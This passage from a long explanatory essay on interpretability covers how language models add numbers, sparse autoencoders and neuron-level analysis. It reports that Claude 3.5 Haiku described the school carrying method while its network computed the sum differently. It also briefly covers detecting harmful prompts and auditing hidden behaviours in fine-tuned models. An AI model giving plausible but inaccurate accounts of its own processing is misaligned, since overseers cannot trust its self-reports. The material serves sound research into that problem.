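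GPT-3 might have memorised the answers or learned a procedure. To find out, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit problems. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They searched for only two written forms ("a + b =" and "a plus b"), so they would have missed sums set out in columns. They also didn't search for two-digit sums, of which there are only 10,000, few enough for GPT-3 to store. But they noticed that many wrong answers looked as if someone had forgotten to carry a 1, which suggested that GPT-3 was calculating.

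Other evidence favoured memorisation. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that models' accuracy at arithmetic correlates strongly with how often the numbers occur in text. GPT-3 could add 12345678 and 87654321, but when *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) dropped the last digit of the second number, the model still answered 99999999 instead of 21111110. It had almost certainly memorised that answer. The correlation is harder to interpret, because an addition procedure might also work better on common numbers if the model represents them more accurately.

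### Adding by rotation

Later models represent numbers partly with Fourier features, which are quantities that rise and fall as the number grows and repeat after a fixed period. A feature with period 10 has the same value for 6, 36 and 96, so it encodes the last digit. Each feature consists of a cosine and a sine, which together give an angle, like a position on a dial. A model can add two numbers by adding their angles.

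Take 36 + 59. On a dial with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36°, and on a dial with period 100 it is 3.6°:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The second dial would be enough if it were exact. But suppose that each total could be wrong by up to 10°. The second dial then only narrows the answer to somewhere from 93 to 97. On the first dial, neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so the same error still leaves a clear 5, and 95 is the only number that fits both. (Neither dial can tell 95 from 195. For that, the model needs a component that keeps growing with the number.)

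In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found this division of labour in GPT-2 XL, which they had fine-tuned to add numbers up to 260. The model got 99.7% of new sums right. They gave it the prompt "Put together 15 and 93" and used the logit lens to see how each block changed the scores of possible answers. The MLP block in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers, and the one in layer 45 raised the scores of numbers ending in 8. Most MLP blocks also raised the scores of numbers near 108, the correct answer.

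They then removed either the slow components, with periods longer than about 10, or the fast ones. Accuracy fell as follows:

| Removed | From attention (%) | From MLP blocks (%) | From both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow components | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| Fast components | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

The errors were what one would expect. Without the slow components in its MLP blocks, the model still got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without the fast components in attention, it was off by less than 6.

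GPT-2 XL had learned periodic number embeddings from ordinary text before the fine-tuning. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture only on sums, it developed no periodic components and reached only 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smallest GPT-2 reached 54.0% when trained this way, but 100% when they gave it embeddings from a model trained on text. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained only on sums, the tokenizer can determine whether periodic components appear. If an answer spans several tokens, the model must work out each part modulo 1,000, which leads to circular representations. If the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and which one the model learns depends on the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights.

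### Replacing a number with a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without any fine-tuning: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On sums of two numbers below 100, these were right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated the residual stream vector at a number $a$ by

$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]^{\top}$$

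The matrix $C$ is the same for all numbers, so only nine quantities are needed to describe each one. A single dial combined with the growing term $a$ traces out a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. The version with four dials is also called a helix.

Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by activation patching. They changed the first number in a sum, then inserted the helix for the original number at that position. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the complete original vector and 3.09 for a polynomial curve. A helix fitted after shuffling the numbers had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit any data. Removing the helix from the vector did about as much damage as removing the whole vector. The helix therefore passes both the use test and the content test for addition. It did less well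 at multiplying by 1.5, where it restored 5.16 of 7.86 points, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. The MLP blocks in layers 14–18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later blocks convert that into scores for the possible answers. What they couldn't find is how the MLP blocks add the angles. They suspect that the blocks use identities such as

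$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

but they did not manage to isolate this calculation. The evidence for a helix of the sum is also weaker in Llama, the most accurate of the three, which they think probably uses a modified method.

GPT-J uses dials even though its numbers also lie very nearly on a line ($R^2 = 0.997$), so it could add lengths instead. When Kantamneni and Tegmark tried adding along the line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums up to 100 right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Positions on a line have to be extremely precise to separate 95 from 96, whereas a dial with period 2 puts them on opposite sides.

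### Many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had looked at individual neurons and reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. Their main results are for Llama 3 8B, where they found an arithmetic circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) in the middle and late MLP blocks were enough to get the right answers.

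Each of these neurons follows a rough rule. On "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all numbers in that range. If another neuron favoured results that end in 8 (an invented example), 158, 168 and 178 would stand out, and a third rule could single out 158. No neuron computes the answer alone. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind, although they required only a 60% overlap between the prompts that activate a neuron and those that fit the rule. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorised sums or a robust algorithm. The rules developed gradually during training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

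Nikankin and colleagues consider the periodic components that Zhou and colleagues found to be only part of a more complex mechanism, but the two accounts often describe the same neurons in compatible ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons rise and fall as the sum increases, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron switches on only when its input is high enough, so one whose input peaks at sums ending in 5 implements the rule "the sum ends in 5". An input with a longer period can produce a rule that the sum falls within a certain range.

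The accounts differ over how much the rules have in common. If a model adds by rotation, subtraction should be the same operation in reverse. The helix worked nearly as well for subtraction in GPT-J, but Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation are not important for any other. However, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that a Llama model reuses its addition machinery for cyclic concepts such as months and weekdays. Probes trained only on sums also found dials with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in these tasks, although the months repeat every 12. Changing the number on these dials changed the answers accordingly. That is hard to explain if the rules are a loose collection for doing sums. "Bag of heuristics" seems a fair description of the neurons, as it was for Othello-GPT, but the neurons share a compact representation of numbers that also works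 for tasks other than addition.

### What Claude 3.5 Haiku computes and what it writes about it

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59, using diagrams of how the model's features contribute to its answer. The diagrams show two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that determines its last digit. Since the last digit is 5, the estimate only has to be closer to 95 than to 85 or 105 for the model to get the right answer.

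This method needs no carrying, because an estimate based on the whole numbers already includes what the units contribute. At school, people learn to add the units and tens separately, so they have to carry a 1 from one column to the next. Yet when the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method, including the carried 1.

Claude's explanation correctly justifies the answer, since carrying does give 95, but it is wrong about what happened in the network. This can happen because a model learns to explain addition from texts in which people describe carrying. Training a model to predict those texts never compares its explanation with the activations that produced the answer.

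One sum doesn't show that models' explanations of their own calculations are always wrong. The case is also different when a model writes out its working before it answers, because later tokens can then attend to the 1 it wrote down. But here a plausible, fluent explanation of one of the simplest things a model does was wrong, so such explanations are only hypotheses about the mechanism. If GPT-3 had written that it was carrying the 1, Brown and colleagues would have learned little about whether it had memorised its sums.

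Models also use different parts to check sums than to compute them. *The Validation Gap* (2025) found that the models it studied compute results mostly in higher layers but detect errors in lower and middle layers, before the result is complete. Adding activations from the higher layers to the lower ones made the models much better at detecting errors.

### Predicting mistakes

Zhou and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got a sum wrong, the error was always a multiple of 10. These results are the only evidence here from GPT-3's direct successors. For GPT-J, 93% of errors were multiples of 10. A model that gets the last digit right but misjudges the size of the sum would make such errors, but so would one that fails to carry a 1 from the units column, which makes the answer exactly 10 too low.

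Kantamneni and Tegmark separated these explanations in GPT-J. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. If forgotten carries caused the answers that were 10 too low, those answers should have come mainly from sums that need a carry, but they didn't come from such sums significantly more often than other errors did. The errors seem to arise in the last step, where the model turns the helix into scores for possible answers. These scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 above and below the answer also score highly. The scores also tend to favour smaller numbers, which would explain why more answers are too low. Errors that look like forgotten carries apparently have another cause in GPT-J, so such errors alone can't show that GPT-3 carried anything.

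Carrying does seem to matter in longer sums. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 have separate pathways for the units, tens and hundreds. Llama 3's tokenizer can't be the cause, because it encodes a number such as 147 as a single token. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studied sums of three or more ten-digit numbers, where models are often off by one in a digit. In its account, the model represents the carry as a continuous quantity that it must round to a whole number. If the columns to the right add up to 0.98 of a unit, the carry should be 0, but a little noise can push it to 1. As this account predicts, errors were common when the quantity was close to a whole number and rare when it was halfway between two.

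Researchers can sometimes use probes to detect a model's mistakes without knowing how they arise. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes recovered both the answer a model was about to give and the correct one, and could predict when the model would be wrong. As with the Othello board, the probes may have done part of the calculation themselves, since other probes could read the digits of the original numbers with 88–100% accuracy. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), probes designed for periodic components could correct up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors, depending on the layer.

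Mistakes in advanced mathematics are much harder to predict. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition to predict from a model's activations whether it would still solve an olympiad problem after changes to the problem, such as different numbers. In the first tests on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe was right 58% of the time (±7.5 percentage points) and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time (±10 points), compared with 50% for guessing. Given its margin of error, the probe may have done little better than guessing.

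## Breaking activations into nameable parts with sparse autoencoders and single neurons

In the experiments on grammar, board positions, facts and sums, researchers chose in advance which concept to look for, such as grammatical number or the owner of a disc. For ordinary text, nobody can write down every concept worth trying. The logit lens needs no labels, but it can only show concepts that are single tokens.

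Researchers have therefore also worked in the opposite order, first splitting activations into parts and then finding out what each part responds to. Neurons are the obvious parts to start with, and GPT-3 has about 4.7 million of them (49,152 in each of 96 layers). For several years, most researchers thought neurons were the wrong parts and trained second networks, called sparse autoencoders, to find better ones. In late 2026 several groups went back to neurons, and a researcher who had helped make the case against them now argues that it was a mistake.

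### Neurons with several meanings

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer, 512-neuron transformer that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A rater scored how interpretable the model's neurons were on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

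Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*, and the usual explanation was superposition. Language has far more features than a layer has neurons, but most features are absent from any given text, so they can share neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates this with three neurons, where neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so using pairs represents no more features than using one neuron for each, but 512 neurons form 130,816 pairs.

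A geometric example shows what sharing costs. Suppose a network has two neurons and has to represent three features. It can give them directions 120° apart:

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Korean text | 1 | 0 |
| Dialogue | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Citations | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Each neuron changes with at least two of the features, so neither has a single meaning. The network can still tell the features apart. If only "Korean text" is active, scoring the activation (1, 0) along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a later neuron that ignores negative inputs will detect only Korean. If Korean text and dialogue are both active, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The two active features still score highest, but at half strength. If all three are active, the activations cancel to (0, 0), and the network can't tell which features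 were present. The scheme therefore works only for features that rarely occur together.

More dimensions leave room for more features. In a space as wide as GPT-3's residual stream, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.009, where 1 means they are identical. If 300 features with random directions are each active at strength 1, an absent feature's score, which should be 0, is typically off by $\sqrt{300}\times 0.009$, or about 0.16. A network could tolerate an error of that size, but with millions of features, some absent ones will score much higher by chance.

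Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation for them. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two as the same. If a network with two neurons represented one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1), both neurons would respond to both features, even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

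### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is the cause, researchers have to recover the directions of the features from the activations, without knowing what the features are or how many there are. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning to rewrite each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_i$ from a long list:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

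The vector $e_i$ detects feature $i$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so $f_i(x)$ is either zero or the strength of the feature. Training adjusts $e_i$, $d_i$, $b_i$ and $b$ over billions of recorded activations, while the language model itself stays fixed. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term penalises a poor copy of the activations, and the second penalises active features. Without the second term, the autoencoder could copy the activations perfectly using meaningless directions. The formula includes the length of $d_i$ because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making its directions longer and its strengths smaller.

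The penalty also makes feature strengths slightly too low. In the example, the activation (2, 0) is "Korean text" at strength 2. If the autoencoder uses strength $a$, the loss is $(2-a)^2+\lambda a$, which is smallest at $a = 2-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the strength comes out as 1.8. Some later designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

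Bricken and colleagues obtained more than 4,000 features from the 512 neurons. The median feature scored 12 out of 14, compared with 0 for the median neuron. The features included separate ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences, which nobody had to specify beforehand.

The method assumes that features add up and that a longer vector along the same direction means more of the same thing. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found exceptions to both. He trained one vector that steered a model towards a different task when added at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards their own task but whose sum steered towards a third, unrelated one. These vectors show that later layers can respond to a direction in more complicated ways than the autoencoder's formula allows, but because Hewitt trained them to have these effects,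 they don't show that a model's own features behave this way.

### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

A one-layer model can't do much, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people used. In May 2024, Anthropic applied it to the residual stream halfway up Claude 3 Sonnet, using autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features never became active, which left about 12 million.

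One of these was the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Beckmann and Queloz use as an example of a concept. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. To steer with a feature, researchers replace its strength $f_i(x)$ with a chosen value $v$ and leave everything else alone, including the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to copy:

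$$x' = x + (v - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

Claude described itself as the bridge when $v$ was ten times the highest strength the feature normally reaches. That is far outside the usual range, so the result is better evidence of what the feature means than of how Claude ordinarily uses it.

A feature for mistakes in computer code gives better evidence that the model uses its features. It responded to misspelled variable names and divisions by zero in several programming languages, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers turned it up on correct code, Claude wrote an error message. When they turned it down on faulty code, Claude wrote the output the program would have produced without the mistake. Both changes fit the feature's meaning, so it passes the content test for representation. The researchers found it without labelling any bugs.

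OpenAI followed in June 2024 with an autoencoder for GPT-4, the closest this research has come to GPT-3 itself. It had 16 million features and learned from activations on 40 billion tokens. To measure what the autoencoder missed, OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power.

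### What the reconstruction leaves out

That last figure is less reassuring than "65% of the variance" or the scores that most papers reported. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong comments, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time typically degraded a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. Tracing a circuit would require autoencoders in many layers at once, which could degrade the model further.

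Bushnaq thought that many people had missed this because of how papers measured success. In an invented example, a model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 when researchers set a layer's activations to zero, and is 2.4 with the autoencoder in place. The autoencoder scores well because it recovers 95% of the difference between 10.0 and 2.0. But language models improve more and more slowly as they grow, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.4 can undo most of the improvement from a large training budget.

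Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on GPT-4, basically agreed but proposed explainability as a second measure of quality, meaning whether researchers can state exactly when a feature becomes active. Neel Nanda replied that converting losses into compute is difficult and that nobody really knew how to evaluate autoencoders, but he guessed that they could be useful despite their errors.

A bigger autoencoder does not necessarily contain the concept a researcher needs. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Anthropic found features for only about 60% of them in the autoencoder with 34 million features. A missing feature is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a concept.

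In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect prompts with a harmful purpose, and published disappointing results. An ordinary linear probe on the full activation detected these prompts almost perfectly, even kinds it had not seen in training. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature couldn't even fit its training examples. With about 20 features it could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new kinds of prompt. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half of the gap. The team then moved most of its effort to other work.

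Autoencoders do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, which tests methods for finding known concepts and steering models with them, according to *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes on a rap about interpretability research. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered models better, and using the mean difference between activations detected concepts better. The notes also describe training autoencoders as more of an art than a science.

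Defenders answer that these tests compare autoencoders with probes on the probes' home ground. DeepMind's team had labelled examples of harmful prompts, and anyone with labels should train a probe. Autoencoders are for finding concepts that nobody has labelled, and on this view a researcher would use one to notice an unexpected feature and then a probe to detect it. I'd be more convinced by

 a count of how often that has happened than by single examples, but the reply is fair as far as it goes, because DeepMind's test says little about discovery.

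### Features that split, move or mean nothing

Discovering features with a sparse autoencoder is of little use unless the features belong to the language model rather than the autoencoder. Barez and colleagues list splitting, duplication and instability between training runs among the method's known failures.

One feature can split into several when researchers enlarge the autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues' smallest autoencoder had a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A larger one had three, including one for digits and one for letters. This splitting may be harmless, like adding detail to a map, but it means the number of features depends on the autoencoder's size.

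A related problem, called absorption, follows from the loss. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. Using both features incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature that points along their sum reconstructs the activation equally well at strength $\sqrt2$, with a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that includes the initial letter, and the "starts with S" feature does not activate on this word. A researcher relying on that feature would wrongly conclude that the model does not represent the initial S.

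The features an autoencoder finds can also depend on its random starting point. Researchers at EleutherAI trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, varying just the starting point, and only about 30% of the features matched between runs. The unmatched features could still be real if each run finds a different sample from a much larger set, but then no single run gives a complete inventory of the model's concepts.

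The most awkward finding is that autoencoders trained on untrained transformers with random weights produced features that automated tests rated about as interpretable as those from trained models. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, so it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

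A random network still gives every token its own vector, and text has structure of its own, so an autoencoder can find features for particular words even when the network is untrained. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation. Average interpretability scores can't identify them, but interventions can, at least one at a time. Turning up a feature for bugs can make a trained model write an error message, which wouldn't work in a random network. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to compare every explanation with explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is, which would require far more interventions than the handful that accompany most lists of features.

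### Back to neurons

Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because there were neurons that nobody could interpret. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a description in terms of MLP neurons can be as sparse as one in terms of autoencoder features, and they used neurons to trace circuits. That October, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire went much further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the original evidence for superposition.

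Some of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, apparently to save space. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the right kind. He blames the unreadable last layer on faults in the architecture and weak tools. He says that with ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in the network's size or training data, he could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer.

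He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks save space by combining unrelated things in a single neuron, the smallest ones should do this most. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. This is a good test of the hypothesis for image classifiers, but a language model has much more to store, so the result may not carry over.

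For language models, Cammarata's evidence comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron's positive and negative directions separately, as two *poles*, because a neuron in a modern model can be strongly active in either direction and may do different things in each. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, that another 7% have two related functions, and that nobody yet understands the remaining 2–4% or so.

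The offshoots are central to *recursive generalization*, his alternative to superposition. One neuron first detected "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's training history connects these inputs, which might look like an arbitrary mixture to someone who saw only the finished neuron. In another case, a tool reported that a neuron for the *Titanic* had an unrelated job, but the neuron turned out to be predicting that the next word was "boat".

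These explanations are plausible, but they depend on someone's judgement that two things are related, and a determined auditor can connect almost any two things. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on the threshold chosen for weak activations and on what counts as one thing, and he recommends treating it as a rough indication.

### Predicting what a neuron will do

A description of a neuron is easier to trust if it predicts when the neuron fires. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then tested the descriptions. One neuron, for example, was described as firing on the percent sign in "the 1%" in writing about inequality. Given only the descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random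 text is an easy comparison, because a vague description such as "politics" would often be enough to tell the two apart.

A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation at each token. Tigges and colleagues switched the neuron off in the range where it is strongly active and substituted the predicted activations. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do if the descriptions were merely plausible.

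The descriptions focus on strong activations, so it matters whether weak ones affect the model's output. The model is a *mixture of experts*, in which each layer has many small MLP blocks and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also studied which earlier components activate a neuron and which later ones use its output. They found that most neurons have a single role or one dominant role, though they note that some are truly polysemantic.

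### The neuron that adds "John"

In November 2026, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined neurons' outputs instead of what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It fires on a text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of John's Gospel, and in both cases it raises the score of "John". The neuron looks uninterpretable from the texts that activate it, and an automated description of those texts doesn't mention the name.

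The sign matters here. In models like Llama, a neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream $h$ and multiplies them:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(w^{gate}\cdot h)\,(w^{up}\cdot h)$$

SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative. The neuron adds $a\,w^{out}$ to the stream. For this neuron, the gate opens only when the second factor is negative, so the neuron always adds a negative multiple of $w^{out}$, and $-w^{out}$ stands for "John". A researcher who looked up $w^{out}$ instead would get the wrong meaning.

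To interpret output vectors, Shone and Dunlap use a successor to the logit lens, the Jacobian lens of Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. They report three findings:

1. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.
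2. A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.
3. It usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to that fact.

The second finding seems to contradict Belrose and colleagues, whose tuned lens corrects each layer separately. Both may be right, because part of that correction approximates what the later layers would compute, and that part would be needed even if a neuron's output meant the same thing at every layer.

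The third fits Hochman and colleagues' picture of distributed recall and adds that the individual pieces can be interpreted. For instance, if a model's knowledge of the fourth Gospel involves a neuron that adds "John", a researcher can see what that neuron contributes, even though switching it off may not change the answer. But "related to the fact" is a loose description, because a neuron for towers and a neuron for Seattle are both related to the Space Needle's location, yet neither connects the tower to the city.

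### What 1.7%, 90% and 1% measure

Cammarata contrasts his 90% with a project that he started at OpenAI in 2023. In that project, GPT-4 wrote a description of each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. It then used the description alone to guess how active the neuron would be at each token of a text, and the neuron's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. By the most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable, meaning that they scored above 0.7. The newer figures come from different tests:

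| Source | Unit | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Neuron | A description predicts the activation at each token | 1.7% pass |
| Cammarata | Pole | An audit finds one main job | About 90% pass |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neuron and passage | A description predicts whether the neuron fires | 95% correct |
| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled case | The neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

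The rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore doesn't measure how much either neurons or tools have improved, because the models are different, the newer descriptions come from better AI systems, and having one main job is an easier standard than having a description that predicts every token. Cammarata would also count a neuron whose two poles have unrelated jobs as two successes. GPT-2 XL is public, so someone could separate these causes by applying the 2026 methods to it and the 2023 test to Qwen3-32B.

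The 1% figure isn't the counterpart of the 90% figure either, because Shone and Dunlap count what a neuron adds on one occasion. A neuron that added "John" in one text and something unrelated in another would pass their test every time, as long as it never added both at once. Their result supports the claim that a neuron's contribution is readable in context, which is what a researcher needs to trace a particular answer, but it doesn't establish that each neuron has one meaning.

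### Clean parts, but more of them

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that the sparsity results of Tigges and colleagues come from one model. The post repeats their test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and asks how many neurons each model has to keep on a token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rises with size in the other three families of ordinary, non-expert models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

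Even if every one of those 286,000 neurons has a clear description, nobody can read them all to explain one token. Larger models may therefore be harder to understand as a whole, though easier to understand neuron by neuron. The post also reports that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent cleanness comes from the router sending similar tokens to the same neurons. It does not yet include this check for the model that Tigges and colleagues used, or a test of Cammarata's 90% figure.

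In another reaction, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the results apply to those companies' unpublished architectures, though at least some of the work probably transfers. The same goes for GPT-3, whose neurons are the older kind without a separate gate.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that computing with overlapping features everywhere would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than the overlap saved. The residual stream needs compression more because, in GPT-3, 4.7 million neurons write into 12,288 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular. If she is right, researchers might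 be able to read individual neurons directly but still need an autoencoder, or something like it, for the vectors that pass between layers.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, gave neurons in open-weight models a practical test like the one autoencoders failed. They selected neurons by what activates each one and what it adds. The selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as DeepMind had found for autoencoder features. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, without any training. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, a task with no labelled examples because nobody knows the behaviour beforehand.

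## Tracing chained facts and planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A list of features or neurons shows what a model can represent, but not how it gets from a particular question to an answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published the first detailed attempt to trace whole answers through a model it was selling, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues carried out the study, which also traced the sum 36 + 59, using the method set out in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). In the two results most relevant here, Claude combines two facts to reach an answer, and represents a rhyme word before starting the line that ends with that word.

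### Building an attribution graph

The MLP blocks are the first obstacle, because each has thousands of neurons that transform the vector all at once. A sparse autoencoder wouldn't help much, since it copies the vector at one point and leaves out the calculation that produced it. Ameisen and colleagues instead trained a *cross-layer transcoder*. It reads the residual stream $x^\ell$ that goes into an MLP block and learns to predict what the block will add. Each of its features can also contribute to the predictions for all later blocks:

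$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training is the same as for a sparse autoencoder, except that the target is the block's real output $y^\ell$. The largest version for Claude had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token.

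The predictions are imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add the missing part, $y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$, back in as an *error node*. They also fix the attention weights at their values from the real run. The resulting substitute gives exactly Claude's output on that prompt. It may respond differently from Claude when the researchers change something inside it, so the method ends with a test on Claude itself.

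With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum. A source $s$ with activation $a_s$ contributes

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

to a target $t$, where the weight $w_{s\to t}$ covers every direct path between them. Suppose a feature that raises the score of "Austin" has a threshold of 5 and these (invented) inputs:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
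| "Texas" feature | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Error node | | | 1 |

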